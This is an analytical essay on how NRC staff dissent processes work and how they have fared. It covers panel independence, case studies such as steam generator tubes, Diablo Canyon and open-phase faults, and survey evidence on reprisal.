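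The exclusion makes some sense, because the panel needs to agree on the issues with the objector and ask questions. Even a surrogate makes this harder, because the panel gets technical answers second-hand. A surrogate also gives the objector only limited protection, since someone could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and colleagues in a small specialty may recognise the author from the argument. If the programme manager acts as the surrogate, they will also help screen a case they submitted.

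### What becomes public

When a case closes, the programme manager compiles a file containing the original objection, the memorandum that set up the panel, the panel's report and the manager's decision. If the employee appealed, the file also includes the appeal, the manager's reply and the final ruling. An outsider who gets the whole file can compare what the panel recommended with what the manager did, which is rarely possible with a non-concurrence.

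Management decides whether outsiders see the file. The employee can ask the agency to release it publicly and to remove their name, but the DPO decision-maker makes the final decision on which parts to publish, in consultation with the agency's lawyers. This is much less open than the 1979 proposal, under which the NRC would have published every opinion with its response. The agency has good reason not to publish everything, since some reactor documents contain security or commercial secrets, but the person deciding what to withhold shouldn't be the one whose decision might look bad if the file were published.

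Employees should at least learn the outcome, because the programme posts closed cases on an internal website and restricts access to sensitive files. Summaries of public cases appear in the agency's Weekly Information Report, while those of private cases go to the commissioners' assistants. If the NRC seeks public comment on a document associated with a public DPO, the official notice must refer to the case. Withdrawn cases stay internal and do not appear on the programme's website.

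| | Non-concurrence | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What it can challenge | A draft document circulating for sign-off | An established agency position |
| Who can file | Employees who contributed to the document or must review or sign it; others by agreement | Most employees; contractors on matters related to their NRC work |
| Who defines the issues | A coordinator, with the employee's agreement | The panel, with the employee's agreement |
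| Who examines the objection | The coordinator, who consults those involved | A panel, normally of three, with one member from the employee's list |
| Who decides | The approver, normally one level above the signer | The head or deputy head of the responsible office or region |
| Effect in the meantime | The document normally waits | The decision stays in force |
| If the programme rejects the filing | The employee can appeal | The employee can only try another channel |
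| If the employee loses | The employee can file a DPO once the agency has issued the document | An employee can appeal; a contractor cannot |
| Who decides on publication | Management | Management |

### How independent is the review?

The panel is reasonably independent of the dispute, but its members work for the NRC. They return to their usual jobs afterwards, and some may later want a post in the office they criticised. One member comes from the employee's list, so at least one reviewer is likely to take the argument seriously, but the other two can disagree.

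It is also hard to find panel members with the right expertise, because the people who understand an unusual reactor best are often the ones who reviewed it. Since the 2026 reorganisation, those people work in the same office as the licensing staff, so qualified members will probably be harder to find elsewhere in the agency. A panel can consult a national laboratory, but the experts there should have no interest in the outcome either.

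The objectives in the 2015 directive referred to an "independent review panel". The 2023 version omits "independent" there, but elsewhere it still describes the panel as independent of the disputed issues. This may be only an editing change, and the rules about the decision-maker are a bigger concern.

In 1998 an employee complained about this kind of conflict, arguing that people who had helped form a position should not take part in reviewing or deciding objections to it. Travers responded by adding the principle to the handbook's sections on views and opinions, but conceded that the wording could not guarantee compliance. He said the principle covered decisions as well as reviews, but neither the 2004 nor the 2023 version applies it to the person who decides. An office director can now help choose the panel for a DPO against a document they approved, and then rule on that DPO. The EDO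 can also decide an appeal about a paper the EDO signed, because the directive has no rule on recusal.

The reorganisation could make this worse for disputes about operating reactors, because the office that oversees those reactors now also runs the Differing Views Program. If that office's director has inherited the Office of Enforcement's duties, the same person could help screen an objection, select the panel and then decide the case. The NRC should avoid this by giving some of these tasks to someone else.

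There is still a reasonable argument for leaving the decision with the office head, who is answerable for the licence and can order the remedy. A temporary panel would not have to deal with the consequences of its ruling. The written report also constrains the manager, because rejecting a strong report gives the employee good material for an appeal, and any outsider who later obtains the file can judge the manager's reasons.

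But this depends on the EDO being willing to overrule a director when both are responsible for meeting the same licensing deadlines. It would be better for the head of another office to decide whenever the usual decision-maker had approved the disputed document. The NRC could also send a case to the EDO automatically when a manager rejects a panel's recommendation, so that the objector would not have to challenge a superior again to get a second review.

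## What happened to the objections that staff raised?

In the best documented disputes, the NRC usually kept the decision that its employee had challenged, though several objections still led to results such as new research, revised guidance or a citation against a plant's owner. An objection could also be correct even if the NRC rejected it. An engineer can be right that a safety analysis has a gap even if the equipment would have survived an accident, and in most of these disputes, the accident that would show whether it survives has not happened.

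### Cracked steam generator tubes

Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, believed the agency was letting companies run reactors with cracked tubes based on a poor analysis. In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core passes through thin metal tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tubes make up more than half the surface of the barrier that holds the reactor's coolant. If one bursts, radioactive material can escape through the steam system without passing through the containment building. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria* (NUREG-1740) counted about 11 such ruptures at Western-type reactors between 1975 and 2000.

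Under the old rule, a company had to repair a tube or take it out of service once the wall had lost more than 40% of its thickness. This suited tubes that corroded evenly. Later, tubes began to develop short, narrow cracks. The usual inspection method, which induces electric currents in the metal, could find most of the larger cracks but could not reliably measure their depth. In August 1995 the NRC therefore let companies judge cracks by the strength of the inspection signal instead of by depth. A tube with a crack where it passed through a support plate could stay in service if the signal was below 1 volt, or below 2 volts for a wider type of tube. The staff accepted that inspections would miss some deep cracks, which would stay in the reactor for another operating cycle.

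Hopenfeld thought the staff had overlooked what would happen if a main steam line broke. The sudden loss of pressure might shake the tubes violently, move the support plates and open cracks that corrosion products had plugged. Jets of water from one cracked tube might also cut into neighbouring tubes. The staff usually expected leaks of less than 100 gallons a minute. Hopenfeld argued that the flow could be more than ten times what their methods predicted, and that the operators might then run out of water to cool the core.

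These assumptions led to very different estimates of risk. For a broken steam line, the staff put the chance of a release that bypassed the containment at about 7 in 10 million per year, assuming operators would fail to respond correctly once in 1,000 times. Hopenfeld assumed they would almost certainly fail and got 1 in 10,000 per year, about 140 times higher. For an accident that began with a burst tube, he assumed operators would fail one time in ten, and his estimate was about 200 times the staff's.

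It took years to get an independent review of Hopenfeld's objection. The documents in the dispute went back to 1991, and the references in an ACRS letter show that the agency was sending its commissioners memoranda about the objection in 1997. In July 2000 William Travers, then the EDO, asked the ACRS to act as the review panel. He explained that the agency had tried and failed to find a panel of suitable staff whom Hopenfeld would accept.

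The committee was a more independent choice, but it had already written four letters on the subject. Hopenfeld raised this, and the committee promised to "attempt to minimize the influence of previous decisions". It set up a subcommittee of four members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with help from consultants hired by the NRC staff. The NRC's transcript lists Hopenfeld among the participants at the October 2000 meeting, where he could argue his case in person. The full committee endorsed the subcommittee's report in 2001. Powers writes in *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity* that one member, William Shack, took no part in the committee's deliberations.

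The subcommittee sided against Hopenfeld on the repair rule itself. It agreed that plants needed an alternative to the 40% limit, considered the voltage thresholds conservative and concluded that the rule could adequately protect the public. It thought he was probably wrong about the jets, because jets in the staff's experiments had done little more than polish the surfaces they hit. It also agreed with the staff about most of the plugged cracks.

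His criticisms of gaps in the staff's analysis fared much better. The subcommittee concluded that the staff had no "technically defensible understanding" of how a violent loss of pressure might spread damage from tube to tube. Robert Spence, another NRC engineer, made the argument more plausible by describing two comparable events during tests of new reactors, with sonic booms and violent vibration. The staff also had no analysis or test results to refute the claim about moving support plates, and no persuasive evidence that the tubes would survive certain severe accidents in which the reactor stayed at high pressure. They had used a fixed multiplier of 500 to estimate the burst of radioactive iodine that the fuel can release in an accident, and this multiplier was inconsistent with the available data.

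These two results are compatible because several of the problems would have existed under either repair rule. The subcommittee could not calculate how much risk the new rule added. It accepted current practice as conservative enough for now and told the staff to investigate the damage mechanisms quickly.

The subcommittee's treatment of operator error is less satisfying. It considered the staff's estimate of one failure in 1,000 consistent with current knowledge for a single burst tube. But Hopenfeld's argument was that several tubes might fail together, so the subcommittee endorsed that estimate only for the case that worried him least. It did tell the staff to allow for several ruptures in their risk assessments until they could show that the damage was unlikely to spread.

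The NRC accepted the committee's conclusions in a letter to someone else who had raised related concerns, and the repair rule stayed in place. The research continued for years. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed the staff's progress in May 2004, according to its *Resolution of Certain Items Identified by the ACRS in NUREG-1740* (2004). Six months later, the ACRS was still explaining to the next Executive Director for Operations how it thought hot gas would circulate through the tubes in a severe accident.

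An independent panel agreed with Hopenfeld that important parts of the analysis were inadequate, but we do not know whether his estimates of the risk were right. No operating reactor had suffered a main steam line break by the time the subcommittee reported. A tube at Indian Point had burst in February 2000, but the cause was cracks on the inside of a bend, and the disputed rule was about cracks on the outside of tubes at the support plates.

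### Earthquake faults at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In 2008 the company reported a newly discovered fault, the Shoreline fault, about a mile from the plant. In January 2011 PG&E concluded that this fault and two others nearby could shake the site about 70% harder than one of the earthquakes in the plant's safety analysis.

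That analysis used three hypothetical earthquakes. The "design earthquake" had a peak acceleration of 0.2 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The "double design earthquake" had a peak of 0.4 g. Peck regarded it as the plant's safe shutdown earthquake, the strongest shaking after which the reactors must still be able to shut down safely. During the original licensing, PG&E had added a third, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the offshore Hosgri fault with a peak of 0.75 g.

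PG&E decided that the plant could keep running because the shaking from the new faults would be weaker than that from the Hosgri earthquake. Peck thought this comparison did not meet the NRC's standard. The Hosgri analysis used more lenient assumptions, for example about how much energy the structures would absorb. For some equipment, the calculated stress was therefore higher in the double design earthquake, even though its shaking was weaker. In *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*, Peck (2015) gave the example of the control rod mechanisms on top of the reactor, where the stress was about twice as high as in the Hosgri analysis. He believed that using the new shaking in the stricter double design calculation would have pushed some equipment beyond its permitted limits.

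Early in 2012 the NRC was about to issue an inspection report that accepted PG&E's comparison as an initial basis for reasonable assurance. Peck refused to concur and asked the agency to cite the company for failing to follow its own procedure for deciding whether equipment could perform its function. The non-concurrence file is public in a letter from Macfarlane (2014), then the NRC's chairman, who sent paper copies to Representative Lois Capps after she asked for it at a hearing.

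Peck's supervisor wrote that the facts were not in dispute and that "the actual questions are procedural". Regional managers and headquarters specialists met on 30 January 2012 and agreed that the new data did not fit the assumptions behind the two smaller earthquakes, so combining them would give a number with no technical justification. The Hosgri comparison was therefore acceptable for now, and PG&E could ask the NRC to approve a method for the fuller assessment.

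Neil O'Keefe, the branch chief who was due to sign the inspection report, later added detailed comments to Peck's objection. He pointed out that stronger ground motion must produce more shaking everywhere in the plant, and said that if the smaller earthquake gave higher calculated stresses, this was because the calculation method was very conservative. This seems a good answer to the claim that the equipment might fail, but it is a weaker answer to Peck's legal argument that the licence required the plant to satisfy all three analyses using the methods the NRC had approved for each. O'Keefe replied that the licence did not make clear where new earthquake data belonged.

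The NRC also seems to have changed its mind. Peck recorded that in August 2011 the agency concluded that PG&E must evaluate the new information against all three earthquakes. By the end of January, the managers had agreed not to ask the company to evaluate it against the two smaller ones.

Peck won two small changes. The draft had said that "the inspectors" found the company's initial basis adequate, and the final version attributed this to "the staff", so the report no longer appeared to give Peck's own opinion. The managers also agreed to cite PG&E for failing to perform an evaluation between June and October 2011. But they rejected the violation he had proposed, partly because it depended on a conclusion "contrary to the staff position". A non-concurrence is meant to challenge the staff position, so this reason did little to answer his objection.

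The managers' main alternative to enforcement was a licence amendment that PG&E had requested in October 2011, which would have made the Hosgri analysis the standard for safe shutdown. In June 2012 NRC staff scheduled a meeting to seek approval for a proposal that the company withdraw this request, as the agenda in Sebrosky's *quick discussion related to withdrawal of Diablo Canyon seismic license amendment request* (2013) shows. They proposed this because a letter of 12 March 2012 had asked for new information about earthquake hazards. Withdrawing the request may have been a sensible way to avoid doing the work twice, but it would have removed the process the managers had relied on when they answered Peck. An amendment would also have given the public notice and a chance to ask for a hearing.

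In July 2013, Peck filed a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) that accused the NRC staff of acting inconsistently with the regulations and the plant's operating licence. His earlier non-concurrence had been about one inspection report. The DPO went to Eric Leeds, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, whose office had established the disputed position. The rules at the time also required Leeds to set up the review panel.

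Emails in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* show how hard it was to agree on what the case was about. When Peck learned that the agency was considering a seismic specialist for the panel, he replied that the DPO was "really not about seismic technical issues". He was willing to assume that all the earthquake calculations were correct. He objected to how the NRC enforced a plant's licence, and he thought the same problem could arise with flooding or emergency cooling.

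Peck also objected that the proposed specialist worked in the same division as a colleague who, he said, had been largely responsible for the agency's position. Peck said this colleague had also made allegations about him to the Inspector General, who cleared him. The specialist was not on the final panel, but another member came from the same division. Peck seems to have been willing to accept this if the colleague had no input.

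The review took 302 days, against a target of 120. The reasons for the four extensions included staff leave, a government shutdown, the wait for information from PG&E and a peer review of that information. Some of this delay was avoidable, but the panel needed some of the extra time to get evidence from the company and have it checked. The agency's current target is far shorter and would leave a panel very little time for this work.

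The panel ruled against Peck in May 2014, according to New Times, a local newspaper. He appealed in June, and Mark Satorius, the EDO, rejected the appeal on 9 September. The agency reasoned in its report that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. On this view, Peck had to show not only that his own reading of the licence was good but also that the staff's was unacceptable, which is much harder when the licence is ambiguous.

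The NRC released the case file within a day of the ruling. By then, the Associated Press had reported on the dispute, Friends of the Earth had posted a copy of the DPO, and Senator Barbara Boxer was planning a hearing. Internal emails released by the NRC show that Satorius wanted the file out as soon as possible and that the responsible office saw no need to redact anything. Peck had also asked for publication. Publication should work this way, although the agency might have moved more slowly for an employee nobody had heard of. The announcement came within an hour of PG&E's own report on the faults, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*.

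**Was Peck right?** In the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck argued that PG&E was operating outside its licence and that this wore away the safety margin, but his summary of the case noted no immediate or significant safety issue. The managers thought the margin was adequate and the licence unclear. Much of the argument in the press was more broadly about whether the plant was safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in *Diablo Canyon*, while the DPO was still under review, that there was "little doubt" Peck's findings were correct. The group is an advocacy organisation, but it had obtained internal NRC emails and memos on the subject.

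Later work has mostly been about the earthquakes rather than the licence. In 2016, the NRC concluded that PG&E's new seismic models adequately accounted for the types of faulting that worried critics, and it relied on that conclusion in considering a later petition. Outside challenges have continued. Friends of the Earth argued that the staff should not have treated the new faults as a lesser case within the Hosgri analysis, according to the NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017). In *Declaration of Dr. Peter Bird in Response to Proposed Director’s Decision*, Bird, an emeritus professor of geophysics at UCLA, responded to the agency's proposed decision on a petition to shut the plant.

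California's review panel has found that the Hosgri fault is the main earthquake source for the plant. Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*, also noted that PG&E's model now has the fault moving faster than before. The Independent Peer Review Panel (2026) was still asking the company to document how this affects the expected shaking. The Shoreline fault was therefore probably less important than it seemed in 2008, which supports the managers. But they had used the Hosgri analysis as their benchmark, and the estimate of the Hosgri hazard has been changing too. Neither finding settles whether PG&E needed a licence amendment in 2011.

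### Seven engineers who petitioned their employer

On 30 January 2012 a power connection at the Byron plant in Illinois broke loose and fell to the ground, and one of the plant's reactors shut down automatically (Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Seven*). Nuclear plants draw three-phase electricity from the grid, which arrives on three conductors. If one conductor fails, the remaining supply is unbalanced, and large motors can overheat or fail to start. The plant's protective equipment may not register this "open phase" as a loss of power, and so may not switch the safety systems to the emergency generators in time.

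Nobody seriously disputed that the design flaw was a problem, but there was disagreement over who should decide what counted as a fix. The Regulatory Review's *NRC Staff Push Agency to Address Escalating Safety Concerns* reports that the NRC had studied the flaw, decided that it was widespread, and acknowledged that it could disable critical safety systems. The industry had begun a voluntary programme, which some NRC staff considered inconsistent with the regulations. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *NRC Staff Raises Alarm on Widespread Nuclear Plant Design Flaw* explains that the agency had written technical guidance but had not ordered companies to meet it.

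On 19 February 2016, Roy Mathew and six other NRC engineers filed a public petition under 10 CFR 2.206. They asked the NRC to order an immediate solution at every US power reactor except Seabrook, in New Hampshire, or shut the plants down. They filed as private citizens, according to Fairewinds' *2.206 "Put Up or Shut Down" Petition*.

The engineers used a public petition even though they had two internal channels. Their own reasons are not on record in detail, but The Regulatory Review pointed out that a petition is more transparent, attracts more attention and offers more certainty about when a decision will come. Another likely reason is that both internal channels require a document to object to, and the engineers' main complaint was that the NRC had not issued an order. They could perhaps have found a paper setting out the NRC's position on open-phase faults and objected to that, but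 a petition let them ask for the order directly.

Two other NRC engineers, Richard Perkins and Lawrence Criscione, had taken complaints outside the formal channels in 2012. Their complaints concerned the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which lies downstream of the Jocassee Dam. Staff had already dissented internally about the flood that would follow if the dam failed. The 2016 petitioners took a more orderly route, because the rule they used obliges the agency to answer a petition once it accepts it.

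On 21 March the NRC agreed to review the petition but declined to take immediate action (The News Courier, *NRC accepts open phase petition, declines immediate action request*, 2016). In May it looked as if the engineers might get much of what they wanted, because staff told an internal committee that they planned to enforce the existing requirements (Lochbaum, *Update on the NRC Seven*, 2016).

The NRC issued a proposed decision in September 2017, and the engineers and the industry's trade association both commented on it. In the final decision, Brian Holian, the acting director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, denied the request for orders (Holian, in *Final Director's Decision on Open Phase Condition 2.206*). The NRC's notice (2017) mentions one revision following the comments, a clearer description of a programme that analyses events that might have led to an accident.

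The petition took about 22 months. Peck's DPO and appeal took 14, so the public route was neither quicker nor more successful. The petition went to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who would probably also have decided a DPO on this subject, but a DPO would have given the engineers a panel and an appeal. The petition instead gave them publicity from the first day and a public written reply to their comments.

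The engineers were right that the fault could happen, because it had already happened at Byron, and the agency agreed that it mattered. Their claim that only binding orders would be enough is harder to judge. To test it, we would need to know how well each plant's voluntary changes detect an open phase, and whether orders would have produced something better.

### Disputes that got less attention

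The famous cases are probably unrepresentative, because they became famous when the objector refused to give up or the press took an interest. Three other differing professional opinions (DPOs) from the same decade were about more ordinary subjects, and at least one ended in a result that both sides could claim as a partial success.

Three employees filed an appeal in November 2006 over how the NRC licensed new plants that process nuclear fuel. They questioned whether the owner of the American Centrifuge, a uranium enrichment plant, had given the agency enough information about possible accidents. They also complained that the review panel had not addressed whether the company's safety analysis was complete.

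Luis Reyes, the EDO, ruled in January 2008, almost 14 months after the appeal. He supported the panel's conclusions and thought the agency's approach was consistent with its regulations. But according to the NRC's summary, he also seems to have given the staff work that the objectors would have welcomed, including revising the guidance for the inspection that such a plant must pass before it starts up, and making sure that the summary of the safety analysis listed the equipment that safety depends on. It is fair to call the appeal partly successful, because although the agency kept its decision, later applicants presumably had clearer guidance.

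One of the three, Melanie Galloway, was an acting deputy division director by the time of the ruling. In 2014 she was among the officials copied on emails about Peck's appeal. Filing a DPO evidently did not end her career, though one career proves very little about reprisal.

In a case from October 2008, an NRC employee named Architzel objected to how the agency intended to close Generic Safety Issue 191, a long-running concern that debris from a pipe break could clog the screens through which emergency cooling water is drawn. A panel reported in March 2009, and Leeds decided the case in May. Architzel appealed in June, and the Executive Director for Operations (EDO) ruled in November. The index in the NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) also lists two memoranda, from June and July 2009, that assigned work "as a Result of" the May decision. Leeds therefore accepted that some work was needed,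 but not enough to satisfy Architzel.

The third dispute was about whether FirstEnergy, a nuclear operating company, had broken the rules by leaving a document out of its reply to an NRC request for information in 2007. Two internal boards had decided that it had not. An employee filed a DPO, and the panel concluded that the boards had "reasonably decided" the question. Satorius, then the head of the regional office, agreed. The employee appealed, and Satorius defended his decision in writing to the EDO. Five years later, Satorius was EDO and ruled on Peck's appeal.

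The wording of the FirstEnergy conclusion matters because a panel that asks whether a decision was reasonable will reject many objections it would accept if it were deciding the question from scratch. That standard is defensible when the dispute is about whether to cite a company for a missing document, since the agency can't reopen every judgement call, but it would be a poor one for deciding whether a calculation is correct.

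### Were the objectors right?

| Objection | Time taken | Result | Was the objector right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tubes | About ten years from the first documents to the ACRS report | Rule kept; more research | Yes about several gaps in the analysis; unknown about the size of the risk |
| Diablo Canyon | 14 months for the DPO and appeal | Position kept; minor changes at the earlier non-concurrence | Disputed on the licence; he did not claim immediate danger |
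| Open-phase faults | 22 months | Orders refused | Yes that the fault was real; unclear whether orders were necessary |
| Fuel plant licensing | Almost 14 months for the appeal alone | Position kept; guidance revised | Partly, judging by the follow-up work |
| Cooling-water debris | 13 months including the appeal | Follow-up work assigned | Unclear |

All of these objections reached an office director or the EDO, so delay was a more serious problem than access to someone with the power to act. While Hopenfeld waited for a panel, companies could leave cracked tubes in service under the rule he was challenging. If he had been right about the risk, the review would have come far too late to be much use.

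The quality of the judging varied more. Hopenfeld got the best review because the subcommittee took his claims one at a time. It found that he was wrong about the jets, that his claim about the support plates was plausible, and that he was right about the state of the staff's analysis. Peck's managers gave him a reasoned answer, but they mostly explained why their own approach was acceptable. A panel that had to mark each claim as correct, incorrect or unresolved would find it harder to reject a whole objection just because its weakest claim is wrong.

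On the third test, whether decisions changed when they should have, objectors did better when they asked for more analysis than when they asked the agency to restrict a plant. This is partly appropriate, because closing a reactor is expensive and the NRC should want strong evidence first. But research can also be an easy way to end an argument. A commitment to study a problem is only useful if someone later checks the result. In the tube dispute, the ACRS asked three years later what the staff had found. Peck had no one to follow up for him. His non-concurrence was already closed when the staff began to discuss dropping the amendment that was supposed to answer his concern, so he had to start again with a DPO.

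## How well has the staff dissent programme worked overall?

The NRC and its Inspector General have reviewed the dissent programme repeatedly since 1987, and the complaints have hardly changed. Cases take too long, many objectors think nobody answered their main point, and a sizeable minority of employees believe that filing would damage their careers. The reviewers learned much less about how often an objection changed a decision that needed changing, which matters most for safety.

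### How many people file, and how often do they win?

King told Nuclear News that employees use the two formal processes about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Older counts are similar. For the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a panel of five managers and a union representative read all 47 case files since the previous review in 1994, 39 from the lower tier of the old process and eight from the upper tier. Employees had to go through the lower tier first at that time, so some disputes probably appear twice, and the number of separate disputes may be closer to 39.

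Non-concurrences are harder to count. For the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), auditors searched the agency's document system several times and found 20 forms from a three-year period. Staff had labelled only seven of them as the rules required, and the auditors thought they could have missed others. Region III's October 2025 objection to the new inspection threshold was numbered NCP-2025-006. If the NRC numbers these cases in order, employees had filed at least six that year.

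| Period | Process | Filings | Per year | Known to have changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to about 2001 | Both tiers of the old DPO process | 47 | 6 or 7 | At least 2 |
| March 2007 to March 2010 | Non-concurrence | At least 20 | About 7 | Not counted |
| King's estimate in 2026 | Non-concurrence and DPO together | Not given | 10 or fewer | Not given |

The 2002 panel came closest to measuring whether the filings did any good. The EDO had asked it to look for employees whose objections had helped the agency or the public but who had never received proper credit. The panel picked 16 candidates and decided that three of their filings were not significant enough. Six others had already received adequate recognition, and the panel thought the remaining seven deserved some. It recommended special awards for two of these seven because their objections had "resulted in changed and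 improved regulatory decisions".

So a panel made up mostly of managers thought that 13 of the 47 filings, or about 28%, had made a significant contribution. This is a respectable share, given that the objectors' own managers had usually already heard and rejected these complaints. It is not a success rate, because an objection could be useful without changing the decision, and some of the six filers who had already received recognition may have changed decisions too. The panel was also looking for people to thank. It considered whether the agency had closed each case reasonably, but its interviews were not meant to reopen cases. The panel could therefore easily have missed an employee who was right but whom everyone had ignored.

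The NRC would struggle to produce a better number for the early years because its records were so poor. In 2000 the Inspector General's auditors concluded that the agency had no accurate list of its DPOs, and one headquarters office could not find any of its lower-tier files from before 1998. The NRC expects nuclear plants to record and correct their own mistakes, yet *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) was still recommending that the agency track which objections "made a positive difference".

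Harrison, a process improvement specialist in the Office of Enforcement, also found wide agreement among the people he interviewed that the number of filings does not measure how well the programme works. The number can fall because supervisors have become better at settling disagreements informally, for example by agreeing to correct a calculation, or because more employees are afraid to file or think it isn't worth the trouble.

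The same interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep the programme even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it values giving its staff a formal reply. Travers, then EDO, took a similar view in 2000, writing that the process "is about disclosure, not about consensus". He was right that objectors' satisfaction is a poor test, since some objectors are wrong and will be unhappy with the correct answer. But if years passed without a changed decision, it seems much more likely that the programme would be failing to catch the agency's mistakes than that the agency would be making none.

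### What did the filers think?

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) drew on interviews with 59 people, including 27 who had filed a differing view or opinion. Of the 21 filers who said whether the programme was effective, 11 said it was not. Only nine of the 27 believed the agency had directly addressed their issues. Three said they would never use the programme again, but 18 said they would, which suggests that people will put up with a poor process if they think the safety issue is important enough.

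Some of the individual cases are worse than the totals. One filer complained that the agency had put someone on his panel to check that person's own calculations. In another case, an office director accepted a panel's recommendations, but the division director who was supposed to carry them out ignored them. A third employee never filed because his supervisor refused to give him time to write up his objection.

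The auditors also described a case in which two panels considered the same objection. Everyone on the first panel reported to a director who disagreed with the objector, and the panel ruled against him. A second panel, none of whose members reported to that director, reversed the decision. One case cannot prove much, and the second panel may have had better information, but we rarely get to see the same objection go before a more independent panel.

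The 2002 panel heard similarly mixed views from the 19 people it interviewed, all of whom had filed objections or helped to review them. The filers were divided on whether the process worked, while the reviewers were generally satisfied.

Ten years after its first audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General called non-concurrence "a valuable tool" and concluded that the process generally worked as intended. The auditors interviewed 17 filers and 26 of the managers who had handled or signed the disputed documents. But 30 of the 43 misunderstood their own rights or duties under the rules, and 32 thought the instructions for answering an objection were incomplete. Some filers thought the process succeeded if management considered their view, while some of the managers who signed the documents thought it succeeded as soon as somebody raised an objection.

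Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two processes from interviews, written comments and an internal assessment. Filers mostly complained about effectiveness, such as whether the reviewers were independent and whether the agency had answered the right question. The managers who decided the cases mostly complained about efficiency, meaning the time and staff hours the cases took. Harrison called this difference the biggest challenge of his project.

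He then compared the complaints with the agency's tracking data and could confirm only the ones about delay, because the tracking systems held nothing relevant to the others. The comparison therefore does not show that delay was the programme's main problem.

### Do people suffer for filing?

The NRC uses "reprisal" to mean harassment, intimidation, retaliation or discrimination against someone who raises a concern. A chilling effect occurs when people are reluctant to speak up because they expect reprisal or expect managers to ignore them. One well-known case of reprisal, or a rumour of one, can have a chilling effect on a whole office.

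Sixteen of the 27 filers interviewed in 2000 believed that some form of retaliation followed a filing. The auditors also listed 30 instances of "perceived retaliation or chilling effect", described by 18 employees. At least 11 of the 30 were complaints about how the agency had handled the case, such as a late decision or a panel that skipped part of the objection. These might well discourage other employees from filing, but they are not punishment. The more serious instances included four about damage to an appraisal or a career, three about investigations or allegations of wrongdoing after someone had filed, and two in which the agency had moved the employee out of their area of expertise.

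To check the claims about appraisals, the 2010 auditors compared the filers' performance ratings before and after each non-concurrence. They found three people whose ratings had fallen in the next rating period, but nothing in the appraisals indicated that the objection was the reason. This is weak evidence either way. In any year, some employees' ratings fall, and the auditors did not report how often this happened to similar colleagues who had not filed. But a manager who wanted to punish an objector would be unlikely to say so in the appraisal.

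The results were much worse in a survey of past filers. About three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after they objected, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed promotions because they objected, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). A quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before making its decision.

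The percentages probably come from one of two surveys described in the Office of Enforcement's study of reprisal and chilling effect, which the NRC released, with some passages blacked out, in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The agency withheld the filers' answers and response rates because so few people had filed that readers might identify them. In such a small group, a few bad experiences could produce a very high percentage, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The study warns against using these surveys to judge the whole agency, and also against using their limits to dismiss what the filers said.

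The second survey covered cases that closed between 2014 and 2016. A smaller share of the non-concurrence filers who replied believed their appraisals had suffered. But the response rate had also fallen, so we can't tell whether treatment had improved or whether the unhappiest people had stopped answering.

Very few employees made a formal complaint. The Office of Enforcement asked several other offices and the staff union, the National Treasury Employees Union, for their figures and concluded that there had been about five reports of reprisal in three years. This number is uncertain because two offices could have counted the same complaint. Nobody could say how many of the complaints were justified. The union thought that grievances over reprisal might be increasing, and wrote in a 2017 newsletter that it still heard from employees who were afraid to raise issues.

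The study suggested that employees may have filed few complaints because the managers they accused of reprisal could end up handling the case, either because those managers took part in the grievance process or because the Inspector General had referred the case to them. The agency had a detailed policy on harassment over race, sex, age and similar characteristics, but it did not cover harassment for raising a safety concern.

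Some filers probably did suffer for objecting, given how consistent the reports are over two decades. Nobody has shown how many.

### How many people stay silent?

Surveys of the whole workforce are more useful for answering this than interviews with filers, which leave out everyone who decided not to file. The surveys show a big improvement that then levelled off. The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. The share who thought people could speak the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. Neither figure changed significantly between 2009 and 2015.

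In the 2015 survey, about 62% of employees were willing to use the formal processes and about 15% were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, which is roughly one in eight of all employees. The remaining 23% or so were unsure and were not asked why. About a third of employees thought that filing hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know.

One in eight is a lot of people compared with ten filings a year. Most of them may never have had an objection worth filing, so the gap doesn't show that the NRC loses hundreds of safety warnings every year. But losing even one important warning would matter.

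Other surveys gave slightly different results. In 2017, 69% of employees believed they could raise a concern or a different opinion without negative consequences, up from 65% the year before, while 17% disagreed. Of the departing employees who answered an exit survey between 2014 and early 2017, 7% gave fear of reprisal as a reason for leaving.

Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, took the reprisal study as proof of the claim in his title. He noted that Renee Pedersen, who wrote the study, had managed both dissent processes for many years and retired the same month it circulated. The study itself describes room for improvement but says that the data do not conclusively show a chilled work environment or pervasive reprisal. It defines a chilled work environment as one in which the chilling effect is "not isolated", for example because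 it affects several people or groups. Lochbaum has a good case on that definition, because a fear shared by one employee in eight is not isolated. However, the agency-wide figures cannot show whether the fear was concentrated in a few badly run offices, which would be easier to fix.

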